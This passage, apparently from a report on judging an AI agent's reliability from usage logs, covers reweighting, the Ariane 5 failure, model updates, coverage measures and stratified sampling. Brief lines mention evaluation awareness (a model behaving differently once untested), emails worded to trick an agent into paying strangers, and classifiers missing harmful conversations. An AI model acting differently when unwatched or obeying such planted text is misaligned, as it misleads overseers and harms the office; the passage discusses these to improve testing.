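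*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that reweighting works only if the two distributions are not too far apart. When the ratios vary widely, a few heavily weighted outcomes dominate the estimate and make it erratic. Statisticians often describe the loss with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the two strata in the office's log, the effective sample size is about 2,720 tasks instead of 3,000, a small loss. For Bishop and Povyakalo's example with the ratio of 51, it is about 500 out of 3,000. Their own method treats the same record as equivalent to only 59 tests. The results differ because the effective sample size assumes that failures are no more common among the heavily weighted inputs than elsewhere, while their bound holds even if all the failures are among those inputs. For a safety decision, the smaller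 number is the better guide unless the owner has reason to think that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows how badly reweighting can go wrong even with over a thousand samples. For 35 kinds of failure, the researchers drew 1,024 responses at a time from altered versions of language models, then reweighted each response by how likely the target model was to produce it. At one setting, the typical estimate was off by a factor of only 1.33, but one was 283 times too low. At a neighbouring setting, a single response had supplied 99.1% of the corresponding estimate, and the new sample happened not to include it. The researchers could not have told from the new sample that this response was missing.

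A tester who can choose the inputs can take advantage of failures that cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language models' failures follow systematic patterns. Its method searches for regions of inputs where failures are common, samples heavily from them, and reweights the results to estimate the overall failure rate with fewer runs than uniform sampling needs. The office's log reflects the opposite choice of inputs, because the owner kept the agent away from the riskiest tasks.

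### Inputs with no test data

If a log contains no payments, none of these methods can bound the failure rate on payments. The ratio bound would require dividing by zero, and importance weighting would have no payment outcomes to weight. Total variation distance gives a finite bound on the overall failure rate, but only by counting the share of inputs missing from the log as possible failures.

A log with no payments in it would be the same for two agents that differed only in how they handled payments, so better mathematics can't tell them apart. The owner needs something beyond the log, such as supervised trial payments or a tested theory of how the agent's skills carry over to payments.

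The same gap can exist inside a stratum that appears well covered. The weighted sum relies on the agent failing as often on future edits as on the logged ones. If the hundred logged edits all changed phone numbers, and next month's edits merge duplicate customer records, the failure rate will be wrong even though the weights are right. Statisticians can estimate how many future inputs will be of a kind not yet seen, but that estimate doesn't show how the agent will handle them.

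### How records become unrepresentative

Users often give an AI system the tasks they expect it to do well. Suppose half of an office's payments are repeats, which the agent gets wrong once in a thousand times, and half are unusual, which it gets wrong once in ten. Staff hand over all the repeats but only one unusual payment in twenty. Out of 1,000 payments, the agent handles 525 and gets about three wrong, a failure rate of 0.6%. If the office then hands over everything, the rate rises to 5%. Because the log would have contained 525 payments, a table like the one above would have shown payments as a well-tested stratum.

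People also correct errors before anyone logs them. If a clerk fixes the account number on an agent's draft payment and then approves it, the log shows a success, but the agent and the clerk achieved it together. A clean log therefore supports keeping the clerk, and it can't show what would happen without the clerk. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem with a self-driving car's safety monitor, and suggest recording simulated drives without the monitor and replaying them with it. An office can more easily save each of the agent's drafts before the clerk edits it.

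Demonstrations are worse evidence than logs because somebody chose them after seeing the results. An agent that fails half the time has about one chance in a thousand of completing ten tasks in a row. But if a salesperson lets it attempt thirty tasks and shows only the successes, there is a 98% chance of at least ten successes to show. A buyer therefore needs to know how many attempts there were and who chose which ones to show.

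Attackers choose inputs because they cause failures, so the owner can't infer much from an input's past frequency about how often an attacker will send it. A wording that tricks the agent into paying a stranger might never occur in ordinary email, then arrive every day once somebody discovers it. Giving the agent the power to pay also changes the inputs, since a fraudster gains little by deceiving an agent that can only write drafts. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, add that hidden malicious code may stay inactive for years until a condition set by its author is met. Similarly, evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can make its later behavior differ from its test results.

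### When "proven in use" carries over

Engineers call a component "proven in use" when they rely on its past operation as evidence for a new application. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Daniels and Tudor argue that a reliability claim likewise holds only for the tested version on the same hardware with the same mix of inputs. After any change, they say, engineers must start collecting data again unless they can justify keeping the old data. Wohlin points out in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* that the mix can change because a system gains new services or its users change their habits.

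Daniels and Tudor also doubt that a record predicts the future even when nobody changes anything. A program that keeps a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. A program that mishandles leap years could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and fail on 29 February 2020. They conclude that statistical models of software failure are usually flawed and recommend mathematical proof of correctness where feasible. Tudor's company sells a tool for such proofs, but that doesn't affect the examples.

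The examples show that hours or runs can be the wrong things to count. A test that included 29 February would have found the date fault at once, and a test with a full counter would have found the counter fault. Carried-over state is much less of a worry for a simple shutdown system that restarts between demands, so the statistical model is easier to defend. It is a serious worry for an AI agent with a growing memory file, and proof is harder to apply to such an agent because nobody has a formal definition of a correct reply to a customer.

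Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think that discarding all evidence after any change can be too severe. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to work out how much less. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket shows what can go wrong when engineers assume that an old record still applies in full.

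### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. The rocket carried two identical units, one active and one on standby. Part of their software aligned the instruments before launch and had no use after lift-off. On the earlier Ariane rockets, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could quickly restart a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds. This had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it for commonality with the earlier rockets, presumably because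 they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The alignment software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, a format that holds values only up to 32,767. The programmers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three had physical limits or a large margin of safety. The horizontal-velocity number was one of those three, and the reasoning was correct for Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 took a different path and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

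About 30 seconds after lift-off, the figure became too large to convert. The standby unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit was running the same software and measuring the same motion, so it shut down a twentieth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow and broke apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

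More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, because Ariane 4 could not reach the velocities that caused the error. For those velocities, its record was like the office's record on payments. An engineer counting launches would have struggled to notice this, because "the first 40 seconds of a launch" sounds like a single stratum and the difference that mattered was in the range of one internal variable.

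Engineers could have tested the unit against Ariane 5's trajectory, but nobody did, because the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the complete flight used a software model instead of the real units, partly because the engineers considered the units already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every assumption in the code about the values it would receive and check those assumptions against the limits of the equipment. An owner who wants to reuse an AI agent's record could similarly start by writing down what the record covers, such as the largest payment, the longest document and the languages.

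### What a claim of improvement requires

Salako and colleagues ask an assessor who wants to apply old evidence to a new situation to state the probability that the new situation is no worse than the old one, and to give reasons for it. The reasons may be that developers fixed known faults, used better methods or added an independent safety layer. Each reason leaves some doubt. A repair can introduce a new fault, for example, so the assessor should look at how often similar repairs have made similar systems worse.

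A change of environment can also support the claim. If the old environment had more of the difficult types of input, and each type looked the same in both, then the weighted sum must be lower in the new one. A record from hard conditions is therefore good evidence of how the system will perform in easier ones. The office wants to make the opposite inference, from a log of mostly easy tasks to work that includes payments.

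They apply the idea to a self-driving car that has driven in City A without a death and is about to enter City B. The target is 95% confidence that the car kills no more than one person per 100 million miles in City B. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the car's death rate in each city is at most a hundredth of that limit. In one version of the model, the assessor is also 95% confident that the car is no more dangerous in City B than in City A.

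| Clean miles in City A | Clean miles still needed in City B |
|---|---|
| almost none | about 80 million |
| 460 million | about 17 million |
| 10 billion | about 112 million |

The middle row shows how much a well-supported claim of improvement can reduce the requirement. But if the assessor is only 80% confident that City B is no worse, the miles in City A don't reduce it at all.

In the last row, a longer clean record in City A increases the driving needed in City B. This odd result comes from the worst-case reasoning of conservative Bayesian inference. Ten billion clean miles suggest that the car is almost perfect in City A, but none of the assessor's stated beliefs rules out a car that is almost perfect there and slightly too dangerous in City B. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience doesn't support believing in such a car. They answer that the assessor should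 then state what experience does support and add it to the model. Ariane 5 is a reason to do this carefully, because its reference system had a good record on Ariane 4 before it failed on the new rocket.

### After a model update

Suppose the company that supplies the office's agent replaces the underlying model. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied a new system that an assessor believes to be at least as good as the old one. If the old failure rate is known and the assessor has confidence c in that belief, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is:

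c × (old failure rate) + (1 − c) × 1

With an old rate of 0.1% and 99% confidence, this gives 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the new system is worse, because the formula allows for a worse system that fails every time. If a short test of the new model ruled out failure rates above 5%, the result would fall to about 0.15%. Even if the assessor were certain that the new system was no worse, the old record would support only the old rate, not a lower one.

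Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who ignores an improvement as a precaution, and treats the new system as if it were the old one, can be too optimistic even when the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an old program never fails and a 10% chance that it always fails. One successful test would show that it never fails. Now suppose that its replacement also never fails in the first case, but fails once in a hundred times in the second. The replacement is at least as good in both cases, yet one successful test of it leaves almost all of the 10% doubt in place, because the improvement has made the remaining fault harder to find.

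An update can also lower the average failure rate while raising the failure rate on the most important tasks. Suppose the new model cuts the failure rate on routine tasks from 0.10% to 0.05%, raises it on irreversible actions from 1% to 4%, and never fails on edits. The weighted sum falls from 0.10% to 0.085%. The supplier can truthfully report an improvement, even though the office will make errors on four times as many payments.

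An engineer can sometimes show that a repair to conventional software affects only one function. Retraining a language model, however, adjusts numbers that it uses for many kinds of task, so even if the supplier only meant to improve its drafting, the owner can't assume that it still handles payments the same way. Changes to the agent's instructions, memory or tools can also have wide effects, and giving it access to the bank account is such a change, even if the model stays the same.

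The office can recover part of the old record's value by rerunning the logged tasks on the new model, in a copy of the office's systems where mistakes do no harm. Those runs are direct evidence about the new version, but they don't test how it handles payments, because the old log contains none.

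## Measuring how much of the input range has been covered

The office's log covers 99% of real use by frequency, two of the three strata on the owner's list, and no payments. All of these figures are correct, so a coverage figure means little until we know what it measures. For AI systems, people have measured the share of real traffic that the tests resemble, the situations on a list that the tests include, and the parts of a neural network that the tests activate. A high coverage percentage is often a poor guide to failures that nobody has found yet, which are the ones the owner wants to be warned about.

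### Comparing tests with real traffic

The most direct method is to sort the tests and the logged traffic into the same categories and compare each category's share of the two. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents in *Trace2Eval*. They sampled about 20,000 sessions from June and July 2026, kept the 14,603 that involved code, and had a language model label each one by task, purpose, technical field and type of user. They labelled 1,531 problems from SWE-bench, a family of coding tests, the same way. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the SWE-bench problems but only 13.8% of the real sessions that received a task label.

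That gap alone means the total variation distance between the two is at least 0.54. The bound adds this distance to the failure rate in testing, so even an agent with a perfect SWE-bench score could fail on more than half of those real sessions. SWE-bench may still be useful for comparing how well agents fix bugs.

Shi and colleagues then wrote a program to pick a better-matched set. It adds real sessions one at a time, choosing the session whose labels are furthest below their target shares. The 300 sessions it picked came within 2.3 percentage points of real traffic on all six lists of labels. But the program matches each list separately, so the set could contain the right shares of students and bug fixes without including any bug fixes by students.

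A bigger weakness is that nearly half of the coding sessions fitted none of the task types. The same is true of 142 of the 300 chosen sessions, so the set has about the right proportion of unclassified requests, though they may differ in kind from those in the full set of sessions. Shi and colleagues also dropped tasks that were trivial or that depended on private files and internal systems, which left 129 for the final test. The test therefore leaves out work on internal systems, which is what an office agent does.

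Two sets of questions can cover the same topics and still differ in difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of each question in 25 benchmarks from the results of models of varying ability, then looked for gaps in the range of difficulty. They proved that if a model improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark may not show the improvement, however many times testers run it. Repeating the test makes the results more precise only for the questions it contains. The same reasoning applies if the model gets worse.

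Hostile inputs are harder to compare with real traffic because no large public collection of real attacks exists. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two standard collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the collections differed measurably from the queries. But attack tests should differ from ordinary traffic, so this result doesn't show whether they resemble real attacks.

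Testers sometimes fill gaps with simulated users, which are language models playing customers. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) distinguishes simulators that do things real users rarely do from simulators that never do some of the things real users do. Missing behaviour is the bigger problem for coverage, because the tests will look varied and still leave it out. Combining simulators that behave differently matched real users more closely than using either simulator alone.

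### What maps of real usage leave out

All these comparisons need a good picture of real use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic gets one without having staff read the conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers. A model then titles each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, the system put 94% in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

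The published results leave out business accounts and all traffic from customers' own software, which is how an office's agent would normally reach the model. To protect privacy, Clio also discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. This removes rare uses, which a tester would most like to know about. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences could be serious. Anthropic's safety staff can see more than the published results show, because their investigations switch off the minimum group size and include some of the software traffic.

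Other companies' usage studies have different gaps. *State of AI* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, classifies about 0.25% of prompts and uses only the first 1,000 characters of each. This would miss an instruction hidden at the end of a long email. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that Microsoft classifies one randomly chosen prompt from each Copilot conversation, with three others as context. A conversation with nine routine requests and one dangerous one will therefore usually count as routine.

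OpenAI sorts ChatGPT conversations into 24 deliberately broad categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that the "Seeking Information" category includes both medical symptoms and celebrity trivia. The researchers also used software to group conversations without a fixed list of categories, and some of the resulting groups showed uses specific to one country.

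An office has an easier job, because it can inspect its own log in full, including which files the agent opened and which records it changed.

### Lists of situations and their combinations

A test set that matches real traffic contains few rare situations. Out of 300 tests, only about three would involve the office's irreversible actions, so safety engineers also list the situations a system must handle and check that each has a test. For a self-driving car, the list starts from its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to drive.

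*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes something like a driving test, with set situations such as following another car or reacting when one cuts in, each at several levels of risk. The test includes routine driving because, in a study the paper cites, over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A list of only unusual hazards would miss most of those crashes. Any list can also omit something ordinary, such as a school bus or a construction zone, so the paper adds a simulation of ordinary traffic to find failures that nobody thought to list.

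Failures often need a combination of conditions. Suppose the office describes each payment by five yes-or-no conditions. There are 2⁵ = 32 full combinations. There are only ten pairs of conditions, though, and each pair has four possible settings (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), which makes 40 settings to cover. One test covers ten of them at once, and six well-chosen tests cover all 40:

| Test | New supplier | Foreign currency | Large amount | Scanned invoice | Marked urgent |
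|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions have over a million full combinations, but eight tests can cover every pair.

These six tests would catch an agent that always mishandles scanned invoices in foreign currencies. But none of them is a large, urgent payment to a new supplier, a classic fraud pattern. An agent that fell for that fraud every time could pass all six. Covering every combination of any three conditions takes at least ten tests, and covering every combination of all five takes 32.

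Ordinary use might also take a long time to reveal the problem, whereas a designed test can create the combination of conditions in an afternoon. If each of the three conditions held for one payment in twenty, independently of the others, all three would occur together in one payment in 8,000 on average.

However, covering every pair doesn't give a failure rate. An agent that mishandled one payment in ten at random would still pass all six tests 53% of the time. The method is good at finding failures that happen reliably under one or two conditions, if those conditions are on the list.

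### Coverage inside a neural network

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests run. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of the code. Each neuron, or small computing unit, responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold, and presented it as a much better measure of test thoroughness than code coverage.

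That was a low bar, and later work was much less favourable. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cited experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reported that unusual failures could still turn up after coverage had reached 100%. These results suggest that neuron coverage is a poor guide to undiscovered failures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title. By the time *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) appeared, several studies had questioned whether such measures helped testers generate useful tests.

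Researchers tried more elaborate versions. Neural Coverage, a leading one from 2023, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that adding tests can lower its score. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the first two tests.

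The Neural Coverage paper proposes counting a test only if it raises the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, running the +5 and −5 tests first gives a final score of 62.5, and running them last gives 100. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

Some newer measures compare a network's response to a test with its responses to the training data. Another, input domain coverage, is based on the inputs instead. A second network reduces each input to a small set of features, and the tester checks how many combinations of those features the tests include, much as in the payments table. Kim and colleagues describe this measure as strongly correlated with fault detection. It also doesn't require access to the neurons, which an office won't have if it rents its model from a supplier.

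### Estimating the share of unseen inputs

A log also contains evidence about the kinds of request that are missing from it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to use such evidence while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is:

share of future requests of unseen types = (types that appear exactly once) / (requests in the log)

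If 120 request types appear exactly once among 10,000 logged requests, about 1.2% of future requests will be of types not yet seen. Each of those 120 requests would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999, and the next request should be new about as often.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the estimate, from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. With a chance of at least 1 − γ, the error after n requests is at most:

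1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 10,000 requests and 95% confidence, this comes to about 5.1 percentage points, so we can only guarantee that the unseen share is below 6.3%. Typical errors are smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. An owner would need about 257,000 requests to guarantee an error of at most one point.

Software testers use the estimate with fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to crash it. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared fuzzing to an ecologist's sampling of insects in a rainforest, with each path through the code as a species. He ran a fuzzer on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the next input had about a seven in a million chance of taking a new path. After 24 hours, the chance was below one in a million.

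Nothing had crashed, and Böhme counted a crash as a new species, so the chance of a new species is also an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input reveals a bug. The bound applies only to inputs that this fuzzer would generate, so it doesn't cover an attacker who makes inputs some other way.

The number of missing types is harder to estimate than their share of future inputs. Böhme used a formula based on how many paths had occurred once and how many twice. His figures imply an estimated total of about 6,400 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, more than the second estimate. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking such estimates on artificial programs where the answer is known, and by changing the unit that the tester samples.

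The choice of unit also affects the Good–Turing estimate. One input can run thousands of pieces of code, and new pieces tend to appear together. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the 100th input enters a long, unexplored branch, and the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that run at least one such piece, which gives 3 out of 100, or 3%. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the older method's. An office whose agent makes dozens of tool calls per task should likewise count the tasks that include a type of call seen only once, rather than the calls themselves.

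The estimate also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the log. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption by design, because they learn which inputs lead to new code and produce more like them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates far understate the risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who trusted the estimates might stop a run that would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the target.

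Similarly, people in an office may give an agent harder work as they come to trust it. The owner deliberately kept payments out of the log, so the Good–Turing estimate doesn't account for them.

### How finely to divide the types

The estimated unseen share depends on how requests are grouped into types. With only three types (routine tasks, edits and payments), no type in a large log will appear exactly once, and the estimate is zero. If every different wording counts as a type, almost every request in the same log appears once, and the estimate is close to 100%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases separately inflates the estimate. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) observes that there is no universal measure of distance between prompts. It also treats the grouping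 of equivalent answers as a part of the measurement that needs its own validation, and the grouping of requests should be validated too.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extended the idea to types that have appeared, but too few times. This is sensible because one success on a type is hardly any evidence. They tested it on data from wearable motion sensors, first using 14 activities, such as walking, as the types. Adding the sensor's tilt to the definition of a type gave 44 types, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The under-covered share of the same data rose each time.

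Pal and colleagues divided a separate set of sensor data more finely, and about 95% of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that the problem is common to machine learning in general. That may well be true, but the matching percentages are weak evidence, because they could have got a higher or lower figure by dividing the data differently.

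A type is useful to the owner if the agent's failure rate is roughly constant within it. Two payments that differ only in the supplier's name can probably share a type. A payment in pounds and one in yen perhaps shouldn't, since the agent could misplace a decimal point in one and not in the other. To decide this, the owner needs to know something about how the agent fails, and can learn part of that from the log.

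### Searching for failing subgroups

The main objection to every measure of coverage is that a covered class can contain a subclass of inputs on which the system fails. Suppose the office has tested 270 edits and six failed, a failure rate of 2.2%. If all six were among the 20 edits that merged duplicate records, the agent failed on 30% of merges and on none of the other edits. The owner would see a well-covered stratum with a tolerable average failure rate, even though the agent would probably fail on some records in the next batch of merges.

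The best response is to search for such subgroups and split any stratum that contains one. An analyst can group the inputs by similarity, calculate the failure rate in each group, and read examples from the groups with the highest rates. Anthropic used Clio this way to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. A Claude model scored each conversation for concern from 1 to 5, and analysts looked for groups where the scores and the flags disagreed.

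Overall, Claude and the classifiers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. An average over all conversations would have hidden these patterns. Because the check treated Claude's scores as correct, it couldn't find harmful conversations that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

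An analyst who searches many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. If an agent's true failure rate is 2% on every kind of input, and the analyst divides 10,000 inputs into 200 groups of 50, three or four groups will probably show a failure rate of 8% or more. The analyst should therefore test a suspicious group on fresh inputs before treating it as a real weakness.

Splitting leaves fewer tests in each new stratum, which raises the upper bound on its failure rate. If 270 edits produce no failures, the upper bound is 1.1%, but if the owner splits them into nine strata of thirty, the bound for each is 9.5%. It makes sense to split where failures cluster, or where there is a specific reason to expect the agent to behave differently, and then to run more tests in the new stratum.

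## Stratified sampling across the real input distribution

So far the owner has had to take the log as it came. Someone who runs tests can choose the inputs, so the office could try its agent on payments in a copy of its systems, where the money goes nowhere, before letting it make a real one. Stratified sampling is a way of choosing inputs that gives rare kinds of task enough tests and still produces a failure rate for real use. The steps are:

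1. Estimate the real input distribution from records of all the work, including work the agent hasn't done.
2. Divide the inputs into strata, according to how likely the agent is to fail and how much harm a failure would do.
3. Write down each stratum's share of real use.
4. Decide how many tests each stratum gets.
5. Draw the inputs for those tests at random within each stratum.
6. Multiply each stratum's failure rate by its share of real use, and add up the results.
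7. Report the failure rate and the number of tests for each stratum next to the total.

The owner should settle the first three steps before seeing any results, because strata chosen afterwards can make the agent look better than it is. The random draw in step 5 keeps the owner from picking convenient payments.

### Operational profiles

The software engineering version of the first three steps comes mostly from John Musa of AT&T's Bell Labs. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), Musa argued for dividing test effort among a program's operations according to how often each is used. If a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will have had the most tests.

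Williams and Musa (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, explain how to build a profile. Engineers list everyone and everything that can start an operation, including other systems and the program itself. They list the operations that each can start and ask an expert to check the list. Then they find out how often each operation occurs and divide that number by the total for all operations. The frequencies can come from system logs, the previous release or business records, with estimates as a last resort. A typical product has between 20 and several hundred operations, and profiling each one takes about half an hour of staff time.

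The office's bank statements are a better source on payments than the agent's log, because clerks made the payments by hand. The list of people who can start a task should include strangers, since anyone who emails the office can give the agent text to read.

Williams and Musa illustrate the benefit with a program that runs operation A 90% of the time and operation B 10%. Each operation contains ten faults, and the engineers have ten hours, enough to fix ten faults. If they split the time evenly, the remaining faults, weighted by use, come to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If they split it nine to one, the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Spending all ten hours on A would be better still by this measure, at 0.1 × 10 = 1, but it would leave B untested, which an office would not want if operation B handled its payments.

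Musa's method allows for this by also considering how critical each operation is. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives the profile of a call-forwarding service in which 15% of operations are fax calls and one in a million is a recovery from a hardware failure. A few hundred tests allocated by frequency alone would almost certainly miss the recovery. Williams and Musa advise testing every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and non-critical. A single test will expose an operation that never works, but it shows little else, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after one clean test is still 95%.

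### The estimate and its standard error

The stratified estimate of the failure rate is the weighted sum from step 6:

estimated failure rate = sum over strata of share × (failures / tests)

Another random draw of tests would give a slightly different answer. The variance measures how much the answer would typically move:

variance = sum over strata of share² × rate × (1 − rate) / tests

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true rate. The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that each stratum's share of real inputs is correct.

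Suppose the owner guesses that the agent fails on 0.1% of routine tasks, 1% of edits and 10% of irreversible actions. The overall failure rate would be 0.28%, with each stratum contributing about a third. The owner can run 3,000 tests. Proportional allocation divides them in the same proportions as real use, giving 2,700 routine tasks, 270 edits and 30 irreversible actions. The standard error of the estimated overall failure rate is then about 0.095 percentage points.

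A simple random sample of 3,000 tasks would have a standard error of 0.096 points, so dividing the tests proportionally gains almost nothing here. Stratification reduces the error when tasks in the same stratum mostly succeed or mostly fail. In the office, knowing that a task is routine doesn't help predict which one in a thousand will fail. Finer strata based on likely difficulty, such as separating payments to new suppliers from payments to old ones, might reduce the error more.

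### Neyman allocation

Neyman showed in 1934 how to choose the number of tests in each stratum so that the variance is as small as possible. His rule follows from asking how much one more test would help. Each stratum adds a term to the variance equal to (share × standard deviation)² / n, where n is its number of tests. For results that are either pass or fail, the standard deviation is √(rate × (1 − rate)). One more test reduces the term by:

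(share × standard deviation)² / (n × (n + 1))

If each of the office's strata had 100 tests, one more routine test would reduce the variance about ninety times as much as one more irreversible action. As a stratum accumulates tests, each further test there helps less. An owner who always puts the next test where it helps most ends up with:

tests in a stratum ∝ share × standard deviation

This is Neyman allocation. With the guessed failure rates, it assigns 2,112 tests to routine tasks, 665 to edits and 223 to irreversible actions, and the standard error falls to about 0.074 points. Proportional allocation would need over 4,900 tests to reach the same standard error.

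Neyman had a practical use for the rule in a Warsaw institute's survey of Poland's working class, because the number of workers varied widely between districts. He thought it unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts where 60% of people were workers as of districts where 5% were. But he advised against dropping the districts with few workers, since together they might contain just as many workers as the other districts, with quite different family lives. Historians dispute who deserves credit for some basic results in sampling theory. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe the dispute as acrimonious, but they consider Neyman's paper pivotal in turning the mathematics into plans for real surveys.

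He also recommended sampling in small units, and compared the choice to a gambler with £100 to bet at even odds. One £100 bet either doubles the money or loses it all, while a hundred £1 bets will almost certainly leave the gambler within £15 or £20 of the starting sum. Tasks from the same day tend to be alike, so an office that tests every task from ten randomly chosen days would learn more from the same number of tasks drawn individually from the whole year.

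Suppose the owner runs the 3,000 tests under Neyman allocation and finds 2 failures among the routine tasks, 7 among the edits and 22 among the irreversible actions. The raw failure rate is 31 out of 3,000, or 1.03%. The stratified estimate is:

0.90 × 2/2,112 + 0.09 × 7/665 + 0.01 × 22/223 = 0.28%

An owner who forgot step 6 would therefore report a failure rate nearly four times too high, because the tests included far more irreversible actions than real use does.

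The standard error doesn't account for mistakes in the shares. If irreversible actions make up 2% of real use instead of 1%, and routine tasks 89%, the true failure rate is 0.38%, and the estimate is off by more than either allocation's standard error. Musa writes in the StickyMinds article that a profile with errors is still far better than none. That is probably right for dividing up test time, where a rough profile is good enough, but an owner who wants to publish a failure rate should recalculate it with the highest plausible share for the riskiest stratum.

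### Quotas and costs

Neither allocation was designed to answer the owner's question about payments. With proportional allocation, thirty clean tests would give an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate for irreversible actions. The 223 tests under Neyman allocation would lower it only to 1.3%. To bound that rate at 0.1%, the owner needs about 3,000 clean tests of irreversible actions alone. These actions make up one task in a hundred, so a uniform draw from real use would need about 300,000 tasks to include that many.

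The inputs may also be hard to find. An office that handles 3,000 tasks a month would need more than eight years to accumulate 3,000 payments and deletions. Running the same 300 payments ten times each would show how consistent the agent is, but it wouldn't provide 3,000 independent tests. The owner would probably have to borrow cases from similar offices or write new ones, and then argue that they resemble the office's own.

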